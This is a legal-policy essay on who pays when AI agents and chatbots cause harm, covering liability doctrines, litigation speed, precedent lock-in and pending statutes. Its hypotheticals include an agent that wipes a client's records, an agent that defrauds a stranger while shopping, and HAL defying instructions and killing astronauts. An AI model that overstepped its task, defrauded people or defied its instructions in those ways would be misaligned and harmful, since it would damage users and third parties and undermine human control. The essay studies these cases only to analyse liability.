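Vladeck would use strict liability only when nobody can reasonably trace the failure to a human mistake or a defect. He wrote about driverless cars, but his reasons apply to AI agents too. He thinks it unfair to leave an innocent victim with the loss, and points out that the companies can spread it through their prices. He argues that a clear rule would save the cost of a futile search for fault and encourage innovation by letting companies predict what they would owe. He would hold all the companies that built the system jointly liable, so the victim would not have to work out which component failed.

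A weakness of this proposal is that the two sides may have to carry out the expensive search for fault to show that none can be found. The wholesaler might spend $150,000 on experts to prove that its $200,000 loss was inexplicable. Vladeck could reply that strict liability should apply whenever assigning fault is impracticable, even if it is not impossible. The rule would then save more money, but it would also cover many more cases than he seems to have had in mind.

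### The agent as an employee

If a human clerk had wiped the records while tidying up the firm's files, the firm would be liable for the clerk's tort. According to Ramakrishnan, several scholars would hold companies liable for AI systems in the same way. Courts would have to extend the law to do this, because vicarious liability normally requires a person who has committed a tort, and an AI agent is not a legal person.

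The wholesaler would then have to show that the deletion would have been a tort if a clerk had done it, and that it fell within the agent's job. The second point is fairly easy to show, since the firm had told the agent to delete files. It would be harder if the agent had done something unrelated. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an agent that goes online to buy party supplies and defrauds a stranger in a separate conversation. Courts might treat that fraud like the chauffeur's private detour on the way from Atlantic City.

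Vladeck takes this problem further with HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He suggests that a machine that sets its own priorities and defies its instructions may no longer be anyone's agent in the legal sense. If courts accepted that, vicarious liability would not apply in the most alarming cases.

Carelessness is also hard to define for an AI agent. A clerk could not check the ownership of 400,000 files in a minute, but an agent might. Comparing the agent with other agents doesn't help much if most firms use the same model, because the court would be comparing the model with itself.

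Comparing a self-driving car with a human driver can mislead. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road at night. Casey recounts that the local police chief at first did not think Uber was at fault, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows and no human driver could have reacted in time. But the car also had radar and laser sensors, which do not need daylight, and investigators later blamed Uber's software.

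Even a sensible standard for the agent could miss the real mistake. Suppose the developer had supplied an outdated list of who owned each folder, and the agent reasonably relied on it. Nobody would be vicariously liable, because the agent was not careless, but the developer may well have been negligent. Ramakrishnan concludes that courts should judge the companies' conduct, not the agent's. He concedes that vicarious liability has the real advantage that it could cover frauds and other deliberate wrongs that cause purely financial loss. But for an honest mistake, the wholesaler would face the same limits as if it were suing over a human clerk.

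### A fund for cars, and other rules for other harms

Abraham and Robert Rabin had earlier proposed a different solution for vehicles. *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019) starts from a comparison with workers' compensation. They expect accidents to fall sharply as cars drive themselves, and most of those that remain to involve no careless driver. In *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, published by Bloomberg Law, they predict that product claims over these accidents will become "inordinately difficult" to decide.

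Once highly automated vehicles make up 25% of those on the road, manufacturers would pay into a fund that compensates everyone physically injured in the operation of such a vehicle. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect.

The plan could make safer cars more expensive and so slow their adoption. Abraham and Rabin suggest that government subsidies could offset the cost. Jotwell's review of the plan notes that snow, bad road design or a fault in the signals between vehicles may also contribute to a crash. Someone would still have to decide whether an injury arose from the vehicle. Workers' compensation officials similarly have to decide whether an accident happened at work, but they can usually do so without examining software.

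The fund would pay the wholesaler nothing, because it covers only bodily injury. A similar fund for agents would also be difficult to design. Deleted records, lost sales and false statements are harder to define and value than broken bones, and people would have more opportunities to invent them.

Differences like these support the other main claim in *Untangling AI Liability*. Abraham and Sharkey think the hardest question about AI is whether to have one liability rule or several. Over the centuries, tort law has moved from many special rules towards a more uniform standard of care. They argue that AI requires some movement back towards special rules, so that negligence, product liability, strict liability or a statute would apply depending on the use and the kind of harm.

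A single model may answer medical questions, handle customer complaints and manage files. If each use has its own rule, lawyers will argue about which one applies, and companies may describe their systems in whatever way costs them least. Abraham and Sharkey can reply that the categories depend on the use and the harm, not on the model. A court could apply negligence to the deleted records and product liability to a car crash even if both systems ran on the same software. This works well for clear cases like these, but less well for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice and encourages emotional dependence.

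### Product, employee, animal or horse

| Comparison | What it gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A company makes the agent and can often correct its faults | The agent chooses steps that nobody specified |
| Employee | The agent receives a goal and works out how to reach it | It has no money to lose, and copies can work for thousands of firms at once |
| Dangerous animal | The agent can do harm that its keeper never ordered | Nobody trained every animal of the species on the same data |
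| Horse | The agent responds to its surroundings while a person gives general directions | People know from long experience how horses behave |

Judge Powell refused to compare cars with ferocious animals because a car needs a driver, but that reason does not apply to an AI agent. Even so, the keeper of a domestic animal is usually strictly liable only if they knew it was dangerous. The delivery firm may never have seen its agent misbehave, while the developer may have heard about similar deletions by other copies of the same model. The usual rule for animals applies to the keeper and not the breeder, so it could leave out the developer even if the developer knew more about the danger.

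If the agent is compared to a horse, the firm would be liable for handling it carelessly, for example by giving it an account that could delete everything. This comparison is a sensible way to judge the firm's conduct, but it doesn't help a court decide how thoroughly the developer should have tested the model. Comparing the agent to a product does help with that, but is less useful for judging the firm's instructions. The wholesaler can rely on both comparisons in the same case by suing the firm for negligence and the developer for both negligence and a defective design.

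## Can case law keep pace with AI?

If the wholesaler sued over its deleted records, the developer would probably have replaced the agent before a jury heard the case. OpenAI added GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the ChatGPT suits, to ChatGPT in May 2024 and removed it 21 months later, in February 2026. OpenAI had already made GPT-5 the default on 7 August 2025, nineteen days before Adam Raine's parents sued.

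Courts take longer. A typical federal civil case that went to trial in the mid-2020s got there about three years after filing, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Court Management Statistics*. A typical appeal took roughly another ten months. In England, Ministry of Justice figures put the average wait for the trial of a larger claim at about a year and a half.

### Model generations per lawsuit

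OpenAI took 15 months to get from GPT-4o to GPT-5. It took at most another 15 to reach GPT-6, which was out by November 2026. If 15 months counts as one generation, then

generations per lawsuit = length of the lawsuit in months ÷ 15.

| Interval | Months | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia*: suit to first ruling | 7 | 0.5 |
| *Garcia*: suit to settlement | At most 20 | 1.3 |
| Typical federal civil case: suit to trial | About 36 | 2.4 |
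| The same, with an appeal | About 46 | 3.1 |
| *Benavides*: crash to verdict | 76 | 5.1 |

These figures exclude smaller updates, which come much more often. GPT-5.1, for example, came three months after GPT-5. The last row applies ChatGPT's pace to a car, so it only illustrates how long a hard-fought injury case can last.

The *Garcia* ruling shows that a trial judge can decide a legal question within one generation of AI. Binding precedent usually takes longer, and how much longer depends on who wins the trial judge's ruling. If Judge Conway had dismissed the whole suit after seven months, Megan Garcia could have appealed at once and might have had an appeal court's decision about 17 months after filing. Because Garcia mostly won, the companies would normally have had to wait until after a trial to appeal. Appeal courts are therefore likely to rule soonest on the claims that trial judges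 reject.

AI can change a great deal in that time. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Someone injured by an agent in October 2025 who sued immediately could expect a trial in about October 2028.

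For some legal questions, the gap doesn't matter. Garcia's complaint that Character.AI did not check its users' ages would apply whichever model the app used. Buick had stopped making the Model 10 before MacPherson's wheel broke, but the 1916 ruling was still useful because it concerned the care manufacturers owe, not that particular car.

### Care that changes without a ruling

A jury that applies the standard of reasonable care can consider any precaution that was available when the harm happened, even if no court had required it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of advanced AI, cites a case about radio receivers. In March 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few tug companies supplied them. Judge Learned Hand held in 1932 that the tugs should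 have had receivers anyway. They cost little compared with a barge full of coal, and he thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a new device.

The ruling came four years after the storm, but the tugs' owners had no excuse for waiting for it. A jury in 2028 could likewise find a developer careless for leaving out a safeguard in 2025 that its competitors were already using. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, thinks new disclosure laws will make such comparisons easier. In an interview for Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), he says that California and New York now require large developers to disclose their safety measures, which had tended to come out only through litigation.

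Companies may also act before any court rules. Suppose a developer expects its chatbot to injure 50 people, with damages of $2 million each, and sees a 40% chance that courts will hold it liable. Its expected liability is $40 million, so it should be willing to spend up to $20 million on age checks that would prevent half the injuries. If only one victim in five sues, the checks are worth only $4 million to the developer.

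AI companies show signs of responding this way. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI announced in October that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. No court had found either company liable. But regulators and legislators were also pressing them, so the lawsuits may have been only part of the reason.

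This incentive depends on companies expecting to be liable. Geistfeld recalls a conference that Carnegie and the RAND Corporation hosted in Palo Alto after ChatGPT's release. The hosts were concerned that people in the industry assumed no legal framework would apply to them until Congress created one. He and a few other tort scholars were there to explain that AI companies could already be sued.

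### What goes wrong when courts are late

Jurors have to decide what a developer should have foreseen years earlier when they already know what happened. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect of that knowledge in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) by asking people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding at a bridge. Of those deciding in advance, 24% said yes, while 57% of those told that a flood had already happened said the city should have taken the precaution. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference.

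Because AI is advancing rapidly, a safeguard that was difficult to build in 2025 may be standard by 2028, and jurors may assume that it was always easy. Fathom, an AI policy organisation, objects that litigation settles the standard of care only after people have been hurt, and leaves the decision to judges and juries who are not experts. Juries have always relied on expert witnesses to help them judge medicine and engineering. But experts on railway brakes in 1870 could draw on decades of experience with much the same equipment, which experts on AI may not have.

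The evidence can disappear too. An expert might want to run the old model again with an extra safeguard to see whether it would have prevented the harm, which is possible only if the developer has kept a copy and the instructions that went with it. (Withdrawing a model from sale does not mean deleting it.)

Many cases that might have answered legal questions settle instead, as *Garcia* did. If a tenth of the at least 26 suits against OpenAI went to trial, they would produce only two or three verdicts, none of which would set a precedent.

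The cases that remain are also unusual. Most early chatbot suits concern deaths, because few lawyers will take a case over a chatbot mistake that cost somebody $200. Frederick Schauer argued in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) that judges tend to treat the case in front of them as typical of those their rule will cover. A judge who has just read a teenager's last messages might require chatbots to end any conversation that mentions suicide. That could protect some users but cut off others who are asking for help.

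These problems are all worse for a catastrophe. Courts learned about railways from thousands of accidents, most of which killed or injured a few people. If an AI system helped somebody release a pathogen, the first case could come after the worst harm had happened. The threat of damages also would not deter a developer enough. If a disaster that would cost $1 trillion has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, but a company that could pay at most $50 billion would expect to lose only $50 million a year.

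*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, proposes that legislatures make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes. A statute would settle the rule in advance, but strict liability alone would not give a developer any more money to pay damages. The paper also claims that the law has "always" treated this kind of risk as abnormally dangerous, which is too strong, since American courts disagreed for decades about whether to follow *Rylands v Fletcher*.

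### Does litigation improve the law?

Several economists have argued that case law becomes more efficient over time even if no judge is trying to improve it. They call a rule efficient if it minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions.

Paul Rubin's *Why Is the Common Law Efficient?* (1977) argues that inefficient rules are more likely to be overturned because litigants challenge them more often. Suppose a fault in chatbots costs users $10 million a year, and developers could prevent it for $4 million. If developers are never liable, users as a group would gain $10 million a year by overturning that rule, and developers would lose $4 million. Users therefore have more reason to keep suing than developers have to resist. If developers are already liable, they would save $4 million by overturning the rule and users would lose $10 million, so developers have less reason to challenge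 it than users have to defend it.

This works only if both sides care about future cases. Rubin recognised that if only one side does, the law will move in that side's favour whether or not the result is efficient. OpenAI expects to be in court for years, whereas a bereaved parent will probably sue once and may reasonably prefer a settlement to a precedent. Law firms such as Edelson, which bring many of these suits, have an interest in future cases, but they must accept a settlement if the client wants one. On Rubin's theory, AI law could therefore come to favour developers.

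George Priest argued in *The Common Law Process and the Selection of Efficient Rules* (1977) that the law can improve without repeat litigants, even if judges choose between rules at random. He reasoned that inefficient rules lead to more costly accidents and that people are more likely to litigate when more money is at stake, so inefficient rules come before judges more often.

Suppose that each year litigants challenge 20% of inefficient rules and 10% of efficient ones, and that judges replace half of the rules they reconsider. Then 10% of inefficient rules become efficient each year, and 5% of efficient rules become inefficient. If g is the share of rules that are efficient, next year's share is

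0.95g + 0.10(1 − g) = 0.10 + 0.85g.

The share of efficient rules settles at two thirds, because at that point as many rules become efficient as become inefficient. If half the rules are efficient at the start, the share takes a little over four years to rise halfway from 50% to 67%, a period longer than three of OpenAI's model generations.

Priest's argument also assumes that an efficient rule stays efficient. In an invented example where new technology makes 20% of rules switch between efficient and inefficient each year, the share of efficient rules settles at about 54%, barely better than chance. The same thing happens whenever the technology changes faster than litigants bring rules back to court. A detailed rule about which chatbot features count as a product could become inefficient in this way. A general duty to take reasonable care is much less vulnerable, because what it requires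 changes with the technology.

In *The Evolution of Common Law* (2007), Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer assume that judges have biases and seldom overrule precedents. But judges can distinguish an earlier case by finding a relevant fact that the earlier judge did not consider. Suppose one court holds that chatbot companies are not liable for what their characters write. A later judge who dislikes that rule could limit it to adult users. The later judge may be biased too, but the rule would now depend on the user's age. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, this process improves the law on average, because the biases tend to cancel out and the new distinctions make the law more precise.

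AI litigation does produce distinctions, such as the one Conway drew between an app's features and its ideas. But she was a trial judge, and the model describes appeal courts, whose decisions later judges have to take into account. Hardly any appeal courts have ruled on AI injuries. A useful distinction can also go out of date. For example, a court might treat agents that ask for confirmation differently from those that don't, and developers might then replace both with a single agent that decides when to ask.

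Anthony Niblett, Richard Posner and Shleifer tested whether case law converges in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (2010). They collected 461 decisions by state appeal courts between 1970 and 2005 on the rule against recovering purely financial losses in tort, all in construction disputes. The same rule might defeat the wholesaler's claim. They found that the law had not settled after 35 years and had developed differently in different states. The parties' relative economic power influenced the results, as did federal decisions that the state courts did not have to follow.

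The study covers one rule in one industry, and a lack of convergence does not prove that the law was bad, since different rules may suit different states. State law can also converge, as it did when nearly every state abandoned the privity rule within about fifty years of *MacPherson*. But courts hearing the construction cases issued hundreds of appellate decisions, and buildings changed fairly slowly. If the law did not settle under those conditions, AI liability law has a poor chance of settling quickly by the same process.

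### The American Law Institute's principles

Lawyers can also try to work out the answers before the cases arrive. In October 2024, the American Law Institute approved a project on AI liability led by Geistfeld, and Ketan Ramakrishnan later joined him. They are writing "Principles" instead of a Restatement because, as Geistfeld explains in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, there are not yet enough cases to restate. The project covers bodily injury and property damage, so the wholesaler could rely on it only if its records counted as property.

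Geistfeld says the drafters are working out what existing doctrine requires once they adapt it to AI, not inventing the law they would like. The first principles they have drafted apply ordinary tort law to AI and require reasonable care from anyone who distributes, provides or releases a model or system. The drafters are starting with commercial providers and will deal with users later.

One plan would divide responsibility according to what each company can control. The developer of the underlying model chooses its training data, so it would be responsible for problems that come from that choice. A second company that trains the model further for law firms would be responsible for the data it adds. The company that runs the finished service would be mainly responsible for monitoring, because a developer that only supplied the model may never see how people use it.

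Deciding when AI is a product has been harder. Geistfeld thinks courts treated physical objects differently from services because a manufacturer's safety decisions are built into the object, so a jury can judge the object without examining the manufacturer's conduct. In early social media rulings, courts drew a line similar to Conway's, between content and the way a platform delivers it. He says that line is of little use for AI because a model produces only information. The drafters need to explain which kinds of information count as products, and the project's advisers were lukewarm about their first attempt.

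The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* seems to do more than apply existing law. Courts have never had a general theory of which information is a product, so the drafters must choose one. Their roughly 60 advisers can point out weaknesses in it before any court relies on it. The *Principles* lists judges, academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among the participants. The companies know how the systems work, but they also have much to gain from narrow rules. Geistfeld says the Institute seeks a range of interests because one-sided work would have less influence.

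The drafters had not yet worked through causation when he gave the interview in May 2026. He expects it to be one of the most contentious subjects, and compares it to drug cases, where experts may know that a drug harms 3% of patients but not whether it harmed a particular patient. He argues that if victims can never prove causation, a developer's duty of care means nothing in practice. He expects some problems of proof will need narrow rules of strict liability.

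Geistfeld predicts that the American Law Institute's whole AI project will take "easily a decade", or about eight of OpenAI's model generations. Parts of it could matter much sooner, because courts can adopt them before the final volume is published. Hawaii's highest court has already adopted the approach to punitive damages in another of the Institute's projects, which is still awaiting publication. A draft goes from the advisers to the Institute's Council and then to the members, who vote at an annual meeting. *The ALI Reporter* (2026) lists no AI draft among the members' votes in May 2026, so the earliest likely vote is in May 2027.

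Even an approved draft will affect the law only to the extent that judges follow it. Many states adopted section 402A within about twenty years, but Justice Callow found no case that relied on the Institute's 1977 recommendation about aircraft.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

English lawyers have moved faster. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed body that explains how English private law applies to new technology, set up a group on AI harms in December 2024. It consulted on a draft early in 2026 and published its final legal statement on 7 July, 19 months after setting up the group. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said the aim was to provide certainty where few cases had reached the courts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026).

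The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concludes that England does not need a new liability regime for AI. Contracts will settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain, and negligence will cover most other accidental harm. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's view that developers or deployers are "highly likely" to be liable when AI causes harm by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. But the Taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model will usually not be liable for unforeseeable uses or criminal misuse of the model, and compares the developer to a knife manufacturer.

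A&O Shearman's *AI liability* doubts that comparison because a misused model could do far more damage than a knife. The objection is reasonable, although the paper agrees that English courts will rarely hold the developer of a misused model responsible.

Some of the statement applies directly to fast-changing systems. The Taskforce expects professional standards to change with the technology, so a radiologist might one day be negligent for not using an AI tool that would have found a cancer. It thinks courts could draw inferences against a company that failed to keep relevant records, which gives developers a reason to preserve old models and logs. It also suggests that an application developer who sends out safety updates may be more likely to owe a duty of care. Developers would still have a reason to send updates because, as A&O Shearman points out, failing to send them could itself be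 careless and would lead to more injuries.

Vicarious liability leaves a gap because an AI system is not a legal person, and the final version also partly fills that gap. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that some duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely, remain with the organisation whoever or whatever does the work. A hospital could therefore have to compensate a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic tool even if it chose and used the tool carefully.

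The Taskforce bases much of its confidence on history, saying that English law "has frequently accommodated novel and disruptive technological developments". That is true, but the law can accommodate a technology without compensating the people it injures. Judges accommodated railways partly through rules that left many farmers and railway workers uncompensated until Parliament stepped in.

The statement does not bind any court, though judges have used the Taskforce's work before. In November 2019 the Taskforce concluded that cryptoassets such as bitcoin could be property, and the following month a High Court judge adopted its reasoning in a case about a ransom paid in bitcoin. That question had a yes-or-no answer, but AI liability depends more on the facts of each case. The Taskforce can tell a judge to ask whether a developer should have foreseen what its agent did, or tested it for longer,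 but it cannot tell the judge how to answer.

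## Will early rulings outlast the systems they judged?

By the time an appeal court decides who must pay for an AI injury, the model that caused it will probably be out of use, but lower courts will apply the ruling to the models that replaced it. *Path Dependence*, an article in EH.Net's encyclopedia of economic history, describes a similar pattern in railway track gauge. None of the equipment that early railways built to George Stephenson's gauge is still running. The gauge survives because new wheels must fit old track and new track must fit old wheels, and railways almost never replace both at once. A legal rule can also outlive the technology that prompted it, an effect known as lock-in.

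### Why the order of cases matters

An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on the steps that led to it as well as on present conditions. Oona Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001) applies this idea to precedent. Each decision makes a similar one more likely, because later judges rely on it. When the law does change, sometimes abruptly, it starts from existing rules. Because judges decide questions one at a time, the order in which the questions arrive can affect the answers.

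Suppose three people sue over chatbots, and each judge must decide whether a chatbot is a product. Each case has an invented score from 0 to 10 for how closely it resembles a claim about a faulty machine. A case about missing age checks scores 7, one about emotional dependence scores 4, and one about wrong medical information scores 2. A judge with no precedent calls the chatbot a product if the score is above 5. Later judges copy the previous decision if the two cases' scores are within 3 points of each other.

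If the age-check case comes first, the judge rules that the chatbot is a product. The dependence case is similar enough to get the same ruling, and the medical case is similar enough to the dependence case to get it too. If the cases arrive in the opposite order, the judge in the medical case rules that the chatbot is not a product, and the other two rulings follow that one. Without precedent, judges would have called the chatbot a product only in the age-check case.

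Real judges can avoid this by distinguishing cases, as Judge Conway did when she separated Character.AI's features from the ideas its characters expressed, but only if they notice the difference. Gillette's *The Path Dependence of the Law* points out that judges who see nothing new in a case have less need to justify their decision, so precedent may discourage them from noticing changed conditions.

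Some evidence suggests that precedent's influence eventually weakens. Lindquist and Cross (2005) studied more than 700 decisions by five federal appeals courts on one phrase in a civil rights statute, from the thirty years after the Supreme Court broadened the statute's reach in 1961. Precedent's influence held steady or grew as the first decisions accumulated, then declined once there were many. One likely reason is that a judge with hundreds of decisions to choose from can find support for either side. The study was narrow, but it is evidence against the idea that the first few cases fix the law permanently. AI law has hardly any appellate rulings, so it is still far from having enough precedents for this effect to appear.

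### When a bad rule is worth changing

People sign contracts, buy insurance and design products around a legal rule, so changing it costs money even if the new rule is better. Bell adds in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that a rule is harder to change when more of the law depends on it.

Suppose that replacing a bad rule costs 10 units and the better rule saves 3 units a year. The change is worth making only if the technology lasts more than three years and four months. It would save 60 units over 20 years, but only 6 over 2 years, less than the 10 units spent replacing the rule.

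A rule about what developers owe their users would also govern later models, so the gain from correcting a bad rule must be counted over all of them. GPT-4o spent only 21 months in ChatGPT, but if ten models in a row each last 2 years under the same rule, correcting it saves 60 units again. A single developer or victim would receive only part of that gain, however, and might not think an appeal worth the expense.

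Delay can also make correction more expensive. Suppose a rule will govern a technology for 20 years, and replacing it would save 3 units a year. The change would cost 10 units at the start, and 5 more with each year of delay as more contracts and later rulings come to depend on the rule. After five years, the change would cost 35 units and save 45 over the remaining 15 years. After seven years, it would cost 45 and save only 39, so the rule would no longer be worth changing, even though it would still do as much harm each year as it did at the start.

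Hathaway suggests that courts consider relaxing precedent where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful. Zywicki's *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law* argues that weak precedent once helped judges produce efficient rules. AI looks like a good candidate for weaker precedent, but that would make it harder for developers and insurers to predict what they will owe.

A more limited option is to overrule only decisions that rest on outdated facts. Healy (2008) treats outdated facts as a possible reason for overruling, and argues that judges should accept elected officials' views on whether facts are outdated only where those officials are better placed to find out. A court could drop a ruling that assumed a chatbot cannot estimate a user's age, without weakening precedent in general.

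### Rulings likely to last

The rulings most likely to last are about what kind of thing an AI system is, who owes a duty to whom, and whether a statute gives a company immunity, because the answers usually depend little on how a particular model works. But a ruling that a certain filter was reasonable for GPT-4o could be out of date as soon as a better filter exists. A jury's verdict on that point would set no precedent, so it could restrict later cases only if appeal judges turned it into a fixed rule.

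Several older rules fit this distinction. Privity, which limited who could sue a manufacturer, lasted 74 years before New York dropped it for cars, and the fellow-servant rule lasted at least 98 years in England. Florida still holds car owners liable for careless borrowers because its judges decided in 1920 that cars were dangerous in use. A 1997 ruling that gave America Online immunity under Section 230 later protected social media companies that did not exist at the time. By contrast, Holmes's rule in *Goodman* concerned one precaution, that drivers might have to get out and look for trains, and it lasted less than seven years.

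Other examples don't fit this pattern. The Chicago appeal court's ruling in *Evans* that car makers had no duty to design for collisions lasted only eleven years. Many states adopted strict liability for aircraft in the 1920s and later dropped it. Connecticut's guest statute, which limited who could sue, lasted ten years, although Alabama's survived into this century. *Goodman* is weaker support than it looks, because Cardozo limited it for being bad advice, and neither trains nor trucks had changed much since 1927.

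*Evans* relied on the assumption that collisions were not part of a car's intended use, and the aircraft rule on the assumption that even a well-built plane could not be completely controlled. Both assumptions soon looked doubtful. A ruling that chatbots merely supply information could fail for the same reason, since an AI agent can also delete files or spend money. If the ruling survived, it might protect developers from claims that have little to do with information. An early mistake about what AI is would therefore probably do more harm than a mistake about one filter.

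A specific provision can also survive for decades if a legislature writes it into a statute. Parliament left the £200 cap on certain railway fire claims unchanged from 1923 to 1981, by which time steam trains had gone from the main lines. A judge can apply "reasonable care" differently as technology changes, but cannot raise a cap set by statute.

### Statutes can become obsolete too

Guido Calabresi, then a Yale law professor and later a federal appeals judge, argued in *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982) that American legislatures had passed many statutes and often failed to update them. A small group that benefits from an old statute can block its repeal, even if the statute could no longer win a majority.

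Calabresi proposed letting judges treat such statutes much as they treat old precedents. If a statute no longer fitted the surrounding law and probably lacked majority support, a court could modify it, or threaten to do so unless the legislature reconsidered. He thought judges already did this indirectly, through strained interpretations and constitutional rulings. The California court's decision to strike down the state's guest statute looks like an example, because the court relied partly on the spread of insurance.

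The main objection to Calabresi's proposal is that judges are unelected and poorly placed to decide what a legislature would vote for today. Calabresi answered that the legislature could always pass the statute again. American courts have not openly adopted his proposal, so injured people covered by an obsolete AI statute would normally have to wait for legislators to change it. Railway workers still sue under the 1908 Act, more than a century after nearly every other American worker began to get no-fault compensation.

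But legislatures can act quickly. Witt notes in *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910* that 39 states followed New York's 1910 workers' compensation law by the end of the decade, while Mississippi's judges took fifty years after *MacPherson* to drop the privity requirement. If statutes spread quickly but are slow to fix, legislatures should use them mainly for questions whose answers will not change with the next AI model, and attach an expiry date to anything more detailed.

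### What the new laws and bills would decide

Most current American proposals are drafts or bills that Congress has not passed. Any bill still pending when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse unless a member reintroduces it.

| Measure | What it would settle, or already settles | What it leaves to courts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Defendants cannot use an AI system's autonomy as a defence | Carelessness, foreseeability and causation | In force since January 2026 |
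| EU Product Liability Directive | Software, including AI, is a product | Whether the product was defective | Due in national law by 9 December 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Injured people can bring federal claims against developers | Whether the design or warning was adequate | Introduced in September 2025; not passed |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Developers and users can be liable for hacking by AI | Whether someone was reckless | Introduced by 1 October 2026; not passed |
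| CLAIM Act | Outsiders can more easily sue developers over AI agents | Whether the agent caused the loss, and how much is due | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Developers owe a duty of care | Probably disputes about whether precautions were reasonable | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | States cannot target model development for three years | How far that ban reaches | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
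| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | The most capable models are products | Whether a model was defective | Model bill for states; no known enactment |
| Florida attorney general's proposal | Companies face penalties if chatbots take part in crimes | Probably what taking part means | Proposed in September 2026 |

AB 316 is narrow and unlikely to become outdated. A developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else caused it.

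The EU directive does much more. It replaces a 1985 directive written for physical goods, which left lawyers arguing for decades over whether it covered software. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence. If a claim is too technical for the victim to prove in full, a court can presume a defect or causation once the victim shows that it is likely. Only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes data they use for professional purposes, so it would not help the wholesaler whose order records an AI agent deleted. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on claims for AI-related fault in 2025.

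The directive does not apply in England, which still uses a 1987 Act based on the previous directive. But Parliament settled who pays first for injuries caused by self-driving cars before English courts had a reported case to decide. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an approved self-driving vehicle compensates people injured while the vehicle is driving itself, then can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove that anything was wrong with the software.

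In the United States, the AI LEAD Act would come closest to a general liability law. It would make developers liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. A company using an AI system would face the same liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It could also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then seek repayment.

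The bill would also invalidate contract terms that unreasonably limit liability and let states keep stronger protections. It would cover any suit that began after it became law, even over earlier harm, so a family could use it to sue over GPT-4o. Its definition of an AI system includes many kinds of prediction and decision software, so the definition should still apply if developers change how they build models, but it may also cover programs that few people would call AI. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that the bill's findings mention teenagers who died after using chatbots, which suggests that early cases can influence legislators as well as judges.

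### A model bill, and bills for particular harms

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* follows the distinction between lasting and short-lived questions fairly closely. It classifies the most capable AI models as products and their developers as the manufacturers. A developer that blames someone else's changes to the model would have to prove that those changes were substantial and caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning would not count. Courts would still decide whether the model was defective, considering how well the developer tested it and whether a person could realistically have stopped it in time.

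The bill covers developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, a threshold that could date quickly. If better methods cut the computing needed for an equally capable model by two thirds each year, after three years the model would need only one twenty-seventh as much and would fall below the threshold. The bill therefore also covers general-purpose models that could cause death or serious injury without human control. That test should last longer, but lawyers will find it easier to dispute.

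The bill would require developers to keep safety records for at least six years after releasing a model, and a court could draw conclusions against a company that failed to produce them. Six years is longer than a typical federal trial and appeal, but the *Benavides* verdict came about six years and three months after the crash. Under the bill, the wholesaler would no longer have to prove that the agent's model was a product, but the court would still decide under existing law whether the deleted records were property. The Future of Life Institute's separate bill for disasters, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would impose strict liability.

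Some proposals cover narrower kinds of harm. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make AI developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Before introducing it, Hawley said it would cover reckless design and reckless use (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, and the wholesaler lost its records through a clumsy tidy-up, not hacking.

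Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act sounds more useful to the wholesaler. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Whether it would cover purely financial loss depends on the final wording.

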